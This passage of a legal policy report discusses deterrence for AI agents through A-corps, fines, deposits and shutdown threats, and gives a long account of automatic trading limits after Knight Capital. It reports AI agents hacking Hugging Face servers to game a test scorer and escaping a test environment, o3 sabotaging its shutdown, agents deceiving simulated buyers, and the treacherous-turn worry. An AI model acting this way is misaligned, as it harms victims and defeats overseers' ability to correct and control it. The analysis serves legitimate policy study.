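An A-corp's owners would normally risk only what they had invested. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in Roman law. A master could give a slave a fund to trade with, and creditors could claim from the master up to the value of that fund, or the full amount if he had ordered the deal. Likewise, courts could make an A-corp's owners pay more if they had ordered the wrongdoing, used the A-corp to hide a fraud, or given it too little money for its business.

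Arbel and colleagues think the law will eventually have to make A-corps compulsory for agents that take significant actions in public, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check beforehand whether it belongs to an A-corp, and some businesses would rather not ask. Businesses would have a duty to check an agent's credentials. An ownerless agent could not obtain any, so the rule would mainly affect it by denying it computing power, which law-abiding sellers would refuse to supply.

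### Whether punishing people is enough

The argument for A-corps begins with the claim that punishing owners and developers will often not prevent harm. Arbel and colleagues imagine a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree, and a legal system that can punish only Walmart. The company could not watch every employee all the time, but the employee knows what they are planning and can easily stop. AI agents are similarly better placed than their owners to prevent harm. An agent's goals come from its training, the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever it encounters while working, so nobody knows them exactly. Checking every step would cost more than the agent saves.

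This argument is convincing when the owner is beyond the reach of the law. It is weaker when the owner has money, because the threat of having to pay can influence even an owner who cannot foresee a particular act. Under strict liability, a company that had to pay for every break-in by its agents could decide not to run unpredictable ones.

The A-corp could even weaken that incentive, because a company could run risky tests through an A-corp with few assets, as it already can through a subsidiary. Arbel and colleagues reply that limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps, and that making owners pay for harm they could not practicably have prevented deters nothing. But the owner could have prevented the harm by not running the agent. They also say the law should increase owners' liability if experience shows the need. Legislatures could also require an A-corp to hold enough money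 or insurance for the risks it takes.

### Whether agents would respond

The next claim is that capable agents avoid whatever gets in the way of their goals. An agent writing software will try another method if the first one fails, and may move its work to a rented server if its computer is too slow. Arbel and colleagues infer that legal penalties would change its choices in the same way. On this view, a fine can influence an agent that feels no fear, as long as the agent knows about the fine and has a goal that losing the money would obstruct.

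*Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, points out that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how fines or prison would deter them. The A-corp proposal addresses this with its "resource constraint thesis", which holds that an agent needs resources to achieve any goal, above all computing power, without which it can't run.

The effect of a fine therefore depends on the agent's goal. An agent that manages a warehouse for years would be hindered if a court seized its stock. An agent trying to win a contest by Friday would lose nothing from a judgment two years later, and one running a downloaded model on its owner's computer doesn't pay for computing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get a high test score, so a fine would not have hindered them unless it lowered the score. They did expect one penalty, the rejection of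 answers obtained by cheating, and reacted by breaking in to learn how the scorer worked. The threat of a penalty can make an agent look for a way around detection, as it does with people.

### Experiments with fines

The clearest evidence on fines comes from *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), which had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and recommend a supplier of toner cartridges. Three suppliers without an environmental certificate charged between 2,800 and 3,100 dollars. Two certified suppliers charged 5,200 and 5,800 dollars and delivered more slowly. The instructions told the assistant to keep costs down and mentioned a state environmental regulation covering purchases above 1,000 dollars. The experiment varied the wording of the regulation and the information about enforcement, with 25 runs of each combination per model.

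In the small-fine version, an audit was unlikely and the fine was 2,400 dollars, the same amount the company would save by choosing the cheapest supplier instead of the cheapest certified one. If the chance of an audit was 10 per cent, the expected fine was only 240 dollars, so under Becker's rule the company does better by breaking the regulation. The table shows the percentage of cases in which six of the models recommended a certified supplier.

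| Model | Regulation "requires" certified suppliers, no fine mentioned | Same wording, small fine | Regulation mentioned as a neutral fact, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 71 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 |

Mentioning a small fine made Gemini and Gemma less likely to obey. With 25 runs per combination, small differences may be chance, but these drops are too large for that. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, because they treated it as a price. When the researchers raised the fine to $7,200 and described an audit as likely, Gemini obeyed every time.

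News of enforcement also had a strong effect. With the neutral wording and a small fine, Grok recommended a certified supplier in 8 per cent of runs, but in 92 per cent when told that another company had been fined. Other pressures could outweigh the rule. With the same wording and fine, the rate fell to 9 per cent or less for every model when an employee mentioned an urgent deadline.

The assistants lost nothing, since the company would have paid the fine. The comparison is still useful because an A-corp's fine would also come out of the firm's account. The results suggest that some agents do weigh penalties, and that a legislature setting them too low could do worse than one that simply prohibited the conduct. Five of the twelve models obeyed the firmly worded rule every time, whether or not the researchers mentioned the small fine.

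### Experiments with deception, deposits and shutdown

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) summarises other studies in which agents deceived the other side of a deal or gave up truthfulness to reach a goal. A trade news article, *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously?* (Nair, 2026), cites a May 2026 New York University study as evidence that agents can develop deceptive strategies on their own.

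Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested whether a penalty would reduce such deception. They simulated an online market in which OpenAI's GPT-4o played both sellers and buyers. In each round, a seller chose whether to make a good or a poor product and how to advertise it. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and could then leave a good or bad rating. In a second version, sellers could also attach a "warrant", a deposit they would lose if a buyer proved the advertisement false.

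As with the deposits proposed for online marketplaces, a large enough warrant makes lying unprofitable if buyers challenge enough false claims. In the experiment, sellers deceived buyers when only ratings discouraged lying, and deceived them less when they could lose deposits. The agents' reasoning also changed.

Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to sanctioning the agent itself, and it gives some support to deposits for agents whose owner is unknown. But the simulated sellers were meant to pursue profit, so losing a deposit worked against their goal. The result is weak evidence about agents that pursue a test score or a programmer's approval. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models may be better at working out which buyers won't complain.

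Agents may also be short-sighted. The Harvard Gazette (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, each ran a vending machine for a simulated year. Eugene Soltes, one of the researchers, said that under constraints like those people face, the agents "reproduce the same myopic and biased behaviors we associate with people." A short-sighted agent would give little weight to a lawsuit that might come next year. The paper on the experiment was still under peer review.

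Threatening to shut an agent down could prompt it to disable its off switch, which would make it harder to stop. *How to Count AIs* describes tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often after reading that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. The tests did not measure deterrence, because the shutdown was not a punishment.

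No published experiment appears to have given agents lasting property, taken some of it for a breach of the law, and measured whether they then broke the law less often. Arbel and colleagues offer an interactive simulation in which sceptical readers can change the legal incentives and watch models respond, but they report no figures from it. Softer sanctions are equally untested. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that businesses' agents limit their dealings with an agent that breaks the rules and restore them after it makes amends. It also considers having lower-ranking agents signal disapproval to the agent directing them, but concedes that the effect is unknown.

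Some sanctions don't depend on the agent's response. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) discusses sanctions for agents that secretly cooperate, for example to fix prices. These include cutting off the agents' communication, limiting how far ahead they can plan, taking away their tools and excluding them from the network. An agent that loses access to a payment service cannot make another fraudulent payment through it, whether or not it understands why. Like prison, these measures protect others by incapacitating the offender, and they require somebody who controls the agent's access.

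### Aiming the penalty at the right agent

Even if penalties influence agents, they still have to reach the agent that caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change what Betty does. If each twin is content as long as one of them gets what they want, Anna may even confess to Betty's crimes to keep Betty free.

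Lawmakers would need to know whether a group of agents is like the first pair of twins or the second. The proposed solution is "thick identity", which means picking out lasting units with stable, coherent goals. Thin identity, by contrast, only links an agent's actions to a person. Seventeen copies of one model may share a goal or compete. Agents built on different companies' models may work as a team, and a single agent may gradually change its model, instructions and memory until little of the original remains. Researchers understand too little of what happens inside the models to settle such questions by examining them.

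The A-corp is meant to make this investigation unnecessary, because agents would sort themselves into units. An agent holding the main key would share broad powers only with agents it trusted to want the same things, since any other agent might spend the money on something else. For example, a copy that wants to book its user a flight to Istanbul could let a copy that prefers Copenhagen look up taxis to the airport, but would not let it buy the ticket. A-corps whose agents misjudged whom to trust would run out of money and disappear, so most of the survivors would be ones whose agents shared goals.

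Penalties can backfire when they fall on those who cooperate. In a public goods game, players decide how many tokens to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone, so each is tempted to let the others contribute. In one human study, the chance to punish other players raised contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), AI agents in a simulation of that study contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less when punishment was possible. Agents that contributed more were also punished more, so the penalties gave them no reason to contribute.

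The sorting argument explains why an A-corp's managers would come to share goals, but not why those goals would be harmless. An A-corp whose agents all agree to defraud customers is coherent, and would go bankrupt only if the courts caught it often enough.

Like-minded agents could also spread themselves across several A-corps. Suppose a group runs 20 of them, each holding $5,000, and each takes $10,000 from customers by fraud and moves it out of reach before a court acts. Even if the courts catch all 20 and seize everything left, the group loses $100,000 and keeps $200,000. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage this. Requiring each to hold more than $10,000 would make this particular fraud unprofitable, but it would also shut out many small, honest users. If one person owned all 20, the registry would reveal the connection.

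The owners' rights could also give the agents less reason to protect the A-corp. As the paper acknowledges in a footnote, an owner whose goals differ from the agents' could take all the money out as dividends and close it. The paper suggests that sensible owners would let successful agents spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. But owners who only want an agent to book flights or answer email may see no reason to pay one.

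### Agents that bide their time

Critics may say that the scheme treats software as human, because punishment works on people by causing pain and fear, which AI agents may not feel. Arbel and colleagues reply that they use words like "want" only to describe behaviour. An agent counts as having a goal if it acts in complex ways that tend to bring something about, whatever is happening inside it. This answers the philosophical objection well, but it also makes the proposal depend on how agents behave, and the evidence on that is still limited and mixed.

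A more serious worry is that an agent could obey the law only while it was weak. It might run a profitable A-corp for years, then turn to crime once it had enough money and computing power to ignore the courts. Until then, its record would look the same as that of an agent that meant to keep obeying. AI safety researchers call this a treacherous turn, and an A-corp might bring it on sooner by helping the agent become rich.

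The authors answer that such an agent would seek resources anyway, and would do so less visibly without A-corps. Regulators could monitor openly held property, and courts could confiscate it. An agent that could pursue its goals lawfully would also gain less by rebelling. These points are strongest while the agent still depends on its registered property. Confiscation is no longer much of a threat once the agent has moved enough of its money and copies beyond the courts' reach. The authors accept that A-corps cannot solve this problem alone.

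They also hope that A-corps that profit from trade would join forces against one that broke the rules. Current models may not be good at this. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes another set of public goods games, in which people punished others 1.66 times for every time they rewarded someone, while the models' ratios ranged from 0 to 0.88. The researchers doubted whether the models understood deterrence. In the simulations in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), the model could choose how severe punishments were. It apparently chose penalties that were too light, and agents that refused to cooperate took over. In one setup, other strategies displaced them after the researchers fixed the penalty at a higher level.

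Finally, successful A-corps might come to own much of the economy. The authors reply that the profits from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps, license them or exclude them from critical sectors. These measures depend on governments staying stronger than A-corps, which a treacherous turn would put in doubt.

### Machine intent without a machine defendant

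Other scholars would change how the law treats intent without giving agents property. In *Crimes without criminals*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2025) sort AI harms into easy, medium and hard cases, and argue that only the hard ones leave a gap in criminal responsibility. A "hard AI crime" is a harmful act by an AI system that no human planned or could have foreseen. For these cases they would stop asking who is to blame and design a system of deterrence for AI, based on the economic analysis of crime that Becker began.

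This approach needs a way to tell which cases are hard. Nobody planned the Hugging Face break-in, but given the warnings OpenAI had received, a court might well find that its staff could have foreseen something like it. The number of cases that count as hard could also shrink with each new incident. The approach assumes that theories of human crime apply to machines, which Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, regards as an open question, especially when agents interact.

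In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that courts can treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional without making the agent a legal person. Courts already infer intent from outward behaviour. In a 1954 American case, a man claimed he was joking when he signed a contract to sell his farm, but the court held him to it because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay propose that courts ask whether an agent's behaviour should count as intentional for a specific legal purpose, and then attribute that behaviour to the people or companies responsible for the agent. To support this, they tested agents and found evidence that they kept pursuing a goal through a series of failures and invented negotiating strategies that nobody had programmed.

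If a court found that OpenAI's agents intended to enter Hugging Face's servers, and attributed that intent to OpenAI, it would remove the main obstacle to a hacking conviction. But it would also convict the company of deliberate hacking that no employee had wanted. Gervais and Nay recognise the danger of turning criminal law into strict liability. They would use criminal law selectively, through offences based on recklessness or on endangering others, which depend on what people did when they put the agent to work.

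Mukherjee and Chang propose using an agent's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it, an approach they call "operational agency". They would treat the goal the system pursued as a sign of intent, what it could predict as a sign of foresight, and its safety features as a sign of how much care people had taken. They would also map how each person, company and agent influenced the others. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates smaller agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Existing rules may not make anyone liable, because the user's request was lawful and general. The map would help a court divide responsibility among the user, the developer and the business that supplied the agent.

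For the Hugging Face break-in, such an analysis would record that the agents pursued the high score OpenAI had asked for, that some of them recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their tasks, and that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. Each finding would help a negligence lawsuit. The agents' reasoning is weaker evidence of intent by OpenAI, since its staff were not reading it during the attack, but it suggests that closer monitoring could have warned them. Both this method and Gervais and Nay's hold a human or a company responsible, so neither would give the victim of an ownerless agent anyone to claim compensation from.

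### What deterrence leaves out

Punishment is meant to deter, but it also expresses blame by publicly declaring that someone did wrong and deserves to suffer for it. Mukherjee and Chang take the term "responsibility gap" from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who described it in 2004. Matthias wrote about machines that learn as they operate, so their makers and users cannot predict what they will do. It seems unfair to hold people responsible for behaviour they could neither predict nor control, but the machine isn't a suitable target for blame either.

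In 2016 another philosopher, John Danaher, described a related "retribution gap". When someone is hurt, people tend to want to punish a wrongdoer who deserves it. If a robot caused the injury, it cannot deserve punishment in the way a person can, and its makers may have done nothing bad enough to deserve it, so the desire for retribution has no proper target. Strict liability can partly close the responsibility gap by deciding who pays, but a company can be made to pay without being at fault, so its payment doesn't show that it deserves blame. Confiscating an A-corp's money could likewise compensate the family of someone an agent had killed, and might make other agents more careful, but many people would not regard it as justice.

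Danaher warned that people whose demands for retribution go unmet could blame scapegoats or lose trust in the law. Blame can fall on whoever was nearest, as it largely did on the safety driver after the fatal Uber crash. Sanctioning AI systems could also give the people in charge a convenient scapegoat. A company whose agent had defrauded its customers might close the A-corp, announce that it had dealt with the culprit, and start another with the same model and instructions. Arbel and colleagues would keep the people who ordered the wrongdoing or carelessly built the system liable. That would make this tactic harder, as long as a court investigates those people too.

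Danaher also saw an opportunity for those who think the law relies too much on retribution. Someone injured by an AI agent could still receive compensation, a full account of what happened, and a change to the system that made a repeat less likely, even if nobody had used the agent carelessly. Experiments on AI agents cannot show whether that would satisfy human victims who wanted somebody punished.

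## Automatic limits in stock trading: the Knight Capital failure

A fine can change an AI agent's behavior only if the agent takes it into account before acting. Stock markets have for years dealt with trading programs that do not take penalties into account. Brokers' computers send orders to exchanges in fractions of a second, and a faulty program keeps sending them until something stops it. Brokers and exchanges therefore use automatic limits, which reject an order or pause trading without checking who sent the order or why. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lacked some of these limits, and a software fault cost it more than $460 million.

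### The missed server

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, described the failure in the order settling its case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the eight servers that ran SMARS, so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors starting on 1 August. A technician did not install the code on the eighth server, and nobody noticed because Knight did not require a second person to check.

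The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. When customers' orders with that switch set reached the eighth server, Power Peg started up without its counter and kept trading after it had filled each order.

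SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

Nobody at Knight intended any of this. The loss came from three ordinary pieces of work done years apart, and doing any one of them properly would have prevented it. Knight was easy to identify and already had every reason to stop the trading, so no threat of punishment could have made its staff try harder during those 45 minutes. They did not know what was wrong, and they looked for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

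Before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff a warning in 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares built up, but had not connected it to the software that sent orders. The positions reached $6.65 billion, growing by about $148 million a minute on average. If they had grown evenly and the limit had blocked further orders, trading would have stopped in under a second. At the same loss per dollar of shares, Knight would have lost about $140,000 on $2 million of unwanted shares.

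### The Market Access Rule

The SEC had already adopted a rule on such limits in November 2010, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, or that let customers do so under the broker's identification code. According to the text in Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, a broker's controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital limit, orders of an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates.

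These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A customer who trades at high speed may want looser checks or none, and could relax the checks if it ran them itself. A broker may hand certain legal checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but the broker handing them over remains responsible for them. That broker must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

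A broker breaks this rule by lacking controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risk. The SEC therefore had to show which controls Knight lacked, and Knight's intentions on 1 August did not matter. The SEC did find that Knight had broken the rule "willfully", but in securities law that word means only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. The SEC also treated the chief executive's certificate as a violation, although it accepted that the wording was a drafting mistake. The certificate stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, when it should have stated that the controls did comply. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, by contrast, requires proof of intent.

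Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The case was the first brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it wrote and installed software, and to adopt the consultant's recommendations.

The standard resembles negligence, since a firm with sensible controls might not have broken the rule even if it had an accident. But a firm can break the rule before anyone is harmed. By the SEC's account, Knight had been in breach since July 2011, a year before the failure.

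### How a price band stops a runaway order

In addition to the Market Access Rule, which works at the broker, a second set of limits works at the exchange. American regulators tightened these exchange limits after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Shares in the brewer Boston Beer fell from $56 to one cent and closed at $55.82, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Clearly erroneous’ trades to be canceled after some stocks dive to pennies* (2010).

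The main remedy was the Limit Up/Limit Down plan, which the SEC approved as a trial in May 2012 and made permanent in 2019. According to the plan's website, every stock has a reference price, the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes, and nobody can trade the stock more than a set percentage above or below it. For large companies' shares priced above $3, the limit is 5 per cent for most of the day and 10 per cent in the last 25 minutes. For smaller companies' shares, the limit is 10 per cent.

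Suppose a large company's shares trade at $25, so the band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. A program sends an order to sell 50,000 shares at any price. The table shows the waiting buyers and what the seller loses on each group of shares compared with the $25 market price.

| Price offered | Shares wanted | Seller's loss without a band | Seller's loss with the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24.50 | 10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
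| $24.00 | 10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $20.00 | 10,000 | $50,000 | No trade |
| $5.00 | 10,000 | $200,000 | No trade |
| $0.01 | 10,000 | $249,900 | No trade |
| Total | 50,000 | $514,900 | $15,000 |

With the band, the first 20,000 shares sell and the exchange offers the rest at $23.75, the lowest price allowed. If buyers take all of them within 15 seconds, or the seller cancels, trading continues. Otherwise the stock's main exchange pauses trading in the stock for five minutes and can add another five. That gives the seller or their broker time to withdraw the order.

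The band stops the sender after it sells 20,000 shares, whether the sender is a manipulator trying to crash the price, a program with a fault like Knight's or an AI agent that has misread its instructions. The band also protects other people, such as an investor with a standing instruction to sell if the price falls below $20.

A price band would have caught little of Knight's trading, however. Knight's orders helped to move 37 stocks by more than 10 per cent, but the band moves with the price, and a 10 per cent move spread evenly over 45 minutes is about 1 per cent in any five minutes. Most of Knight's loss came from the number of shares it traded, which only a limit on the size of its position would have capped.

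Unlike a bug, a manipulator can also learn the band's width and stay inside it. Catching that person requires records of who traded. After the flash crash, the SEC ordered a system to keep such records, the Consolidated Audit Trail, and it has used the data to prosecute an alleged $47 million scheme to trade ahead of other people's orders. According to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*, the agency formally adopted the system in 2016, and in November 2026 the industry was still fighting over its cost and conservative critics were still objecting to the personal data it collects. Price bands need no personal data, and regulators approved them within about two years of the crash.

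### Halting the whole market and cancelling trades

A market-wide halt stops trading in every stock when a broad index falls too far in a day. The United States already had such halts during the 2010 flash crash, and the SEC described them to Congress afterward, but the market did not fall far enough to trigger them. Regulators then lowered the threshold so that a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 would trigger the first halt.

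Exchanges can also cancel completed trades. On the day of the flash crash, Nasdaq and other markets announced that they would cancel trades at prices more than 60 per cent away from the last price before the plunge. Someone who had bought a $50 share for $20.50 kept it, while someone who had paid $19.50 had the trade cancelled. Neither could have known the cut-off when they bought, because the exchanges chose it afterwards. The SEC then worked with the exchanges on clearer rules.

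Those rules applied in the Knight case. The Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012) reported that the New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, where the price had been at least 30 per cent above or below the opening price. According to *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012), in which the campaign group Better Markets relays a Wall Street Journal report, Knight wanted to cancel more, but the SEC held to the rules. In a statement quoted by the law firm CMS (2012), the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, credited the new pauses on individual stocks and the clear cancellation rules with limiting the damage, though she was judging her own agency's measures. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reported that the SEC had no concrete plan to change the cancellation rules afterwards.

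Holding to the rules also protected traders who had done nothing wrong. Cancelling every mistaken trade would have returned most of Knight's money but taken away these traders' gains, and some of them had probably bought or sold other shares because of those gains. A trading firm that expected to get its money back after every software fault would also have less reason to test its software. Instead, the market punished Knight heavily. The Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reports that Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days. Other firms had to rescue Knight, and it merged with one of them.

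### Whether halts calm a market

The SEC argued in 2010 that a pause gives new buyers time to appear and the market time to find a reasonable price. This argument is most convincing when the price is plainly wrong, as when Boston Beer's shares fell to one cent.

Some economists think that the prospect of a trading halt can speed up selling, which they call the magnet effect. A fund that must sell today has a reason to sell at once if the index nears the level at which trading stops, because it may not get another chance. If many funds do this, they push the index to that level. China's experience in January 2016 seemed to support this. Its new rules paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, when the whole session lasted less than half an hour. Regulators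 then suspended the rules. Prices might have fallen anyway, since investors were already worried about the economy, but the limits were only two points apart, which left sellers very little time once trading resumed.

Price bands are less exposed to this problem because people can keep trading inside the band, and a pause on one stock lasts minutes. But if a company announces that its main product is unsafe, and its shares drop in value from $25 to $15, the band delays honest sellers. The pauses exist partly for this case. They accommodate fundamental price moves, while the bands stop erroneous trades and momentary gaps in trading (Federal Register, 2013). Even so, an investor who needs cash at once has to wait, and the exchange cannot tell at first whether a fall reflects real news.

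The evidence on which effect is stronger is hard to interpret. Two SEC researchers, Moise and Flaherty (2017), compared how often pauses and clearly erroneous trades happened before and after the price bands were introduced. Researchers can use these counts to tell whether such trades became rarer. To learn whether a pause calms sellers, they would also need to know what the same stock would have done without one, which they cannot observe.

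### AI agents that trade

In 2026 several brokers began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts. At Robinhood, an agent such as Anthropic's Claude can read a customer's balance and buy and sell shares in a separate account, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. Robinhood warns that such trading can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time."

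As of December 2026, there is no known American rule written specifically for AI trading agents. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, has published *Emerging Trend in GenAI* by Ruppert, one of its executives. He mentions agents that exceed their authority or pursue badly designed rewards, but the document creates no new requirements. In June two Democratic members of Congress, Foster and Sherman (2026), wrote to the SEC to ask how it would oversee agents that trade for customers. They also asked about the legal responsibilities of brokers, developers and the agents themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026). The SEC held a roundtable in November, but its announced subject was machine-readable data (SEC, 2026).

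FINRA holds that its rules and the securities laws apply whatever technology a firm uses. The broker that sends an AI agent's order to an exchange must therefore still check it under the Market Access Rule, and the price bands apply to it as to any other order. Robinhood (2026) states in its terms that it does not supervise or audit customers' agents, but a broker can comply with the rule without knowing anything about the agent, because the rule concerns orders.

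The rule protects the customer much less. Suppose someone puts $20,000 in an account and the agent spends it all on one failing company. The order is paid for, plausible in size and close to the market price, so it passes every check. Finder's *What happens to your money* compared the terms of five trading platforms and found that all of them leave such losses with the customer. Some provide limits that help, such as Coinbase, which keeps the agent's money in a separate account and lets the customer cap each trade. Webull connects the agent to the customer's main account, and Finder found no separate account for the agent in its terms.

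### What stock markets have that other places lack

Automatic limits work well in stock trading partly because orders pass through a few places that regulators can reach. Fourteen exchanges and FINRA run the price-band plan together, and two data processors calculate the bands for all of them. The internet has no comparable central points of control. When OpenAI closed one of its agents' routes out of the test environment in July 2026, the agents found another. Detecting intruders, repairing flaws and shutting off cloud accounts still help, but each defender protects only its own systems. A website can limit what people post, but a writer it rejects can publish elsewhere. Cars and factory machines have no central point of control either, so their makers have to build limits into each one.

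An exchange can also undo a trade by changing its records, although this is imperfect because the buyer may already have sold the shares. Outside an exchange, harm often cannot be undone, most obviously when someone dies. Finder describes an AI trading program called Lobstar Wilde, which an OpenAI employee set up in February 2026 with $50,000 and an instruction to "make no mistakes". Within three days it tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency but sent everything it had, about a quarter of a million dollars by its own account. A bank might have recalled the payment, but nobody can reverse a transfer on a cryptocurrency network. Hugging Face could cancel stolen passwords but could not make the agents unread the files they had copied. Readers who believed the attack on Scott Shambaugh may never see a correction.

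Delaying an action can sometimes work in place of reversing it. If the software holding Lobstar Wilde's money had delayed any payment above $1,000 by a day, its owner could have stopped the transfer. A platform could likewise hold a new account's first posts for review. These delays would also hold up honest payments and timely posts.

Finally, a computer can compare a stock's price with its price a few seconds earlier. Few harms can be measured this way. An agent using a stolen password looks like the password's owner. The attack on Shambaugh was a single blog post of ordinary length, so limits on size or frequency would not have caught it. A filter would have had to judge whether its claims were true. Physical danger is often easier to measure. A fuse cuts the current when it gets too high, and a machine can stop when its speed or temperature passes a limit. But the measurement has to capture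 the danger. Uber's test car, for example, detected Elaine Herzberg but never recognised her as a pedestrian.

### Who has to install the limits

Firms have to be made to install these limits, usually by the threat of a penalty. The Market Access Rule would do little if the SEC could not fine brokers, so punishment still has a part in a defence that ignores who caused the harm. But the SEC knows which firms are brokers before anything goes wrong, and they need its permission to stay in business. It can punish them without tracing an order to its sender or establishing why it was sent.

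The threat of punishment did not prevent Knight's failure. The firm was already risking its own money, and the $12 million fine was less than 3 per cent of what it lost. Its staff left the gap in its controls open because none of them had foreseen this failure, and a larger fine would not have helped them foresee it. A rule that requires a specific control, such as a capital limit that blocks orders, does not depend on the firm foreseeing every accident.

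Even then a firm may comply only on paper. Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls and found them sufficient. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when another of its systems used test data in live trading. Knight corrected that system but did not look for the same weakness elsewhere. The SEC brought its case only after the much larger loss, a year into the breach. An inspector could have found the gap earlier by asking to see an oversized order rejected.

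A legislature could place similar duties on other businesses that control access, such as payment companies and cloud providers, and these duties would work even on an agent with no owner. Often no business controls access to a cryptocurrency network, so a law capping Lobstar Wilde's payments would have had to bind whoever wrote its wallet software, or the employee who gave it the money.
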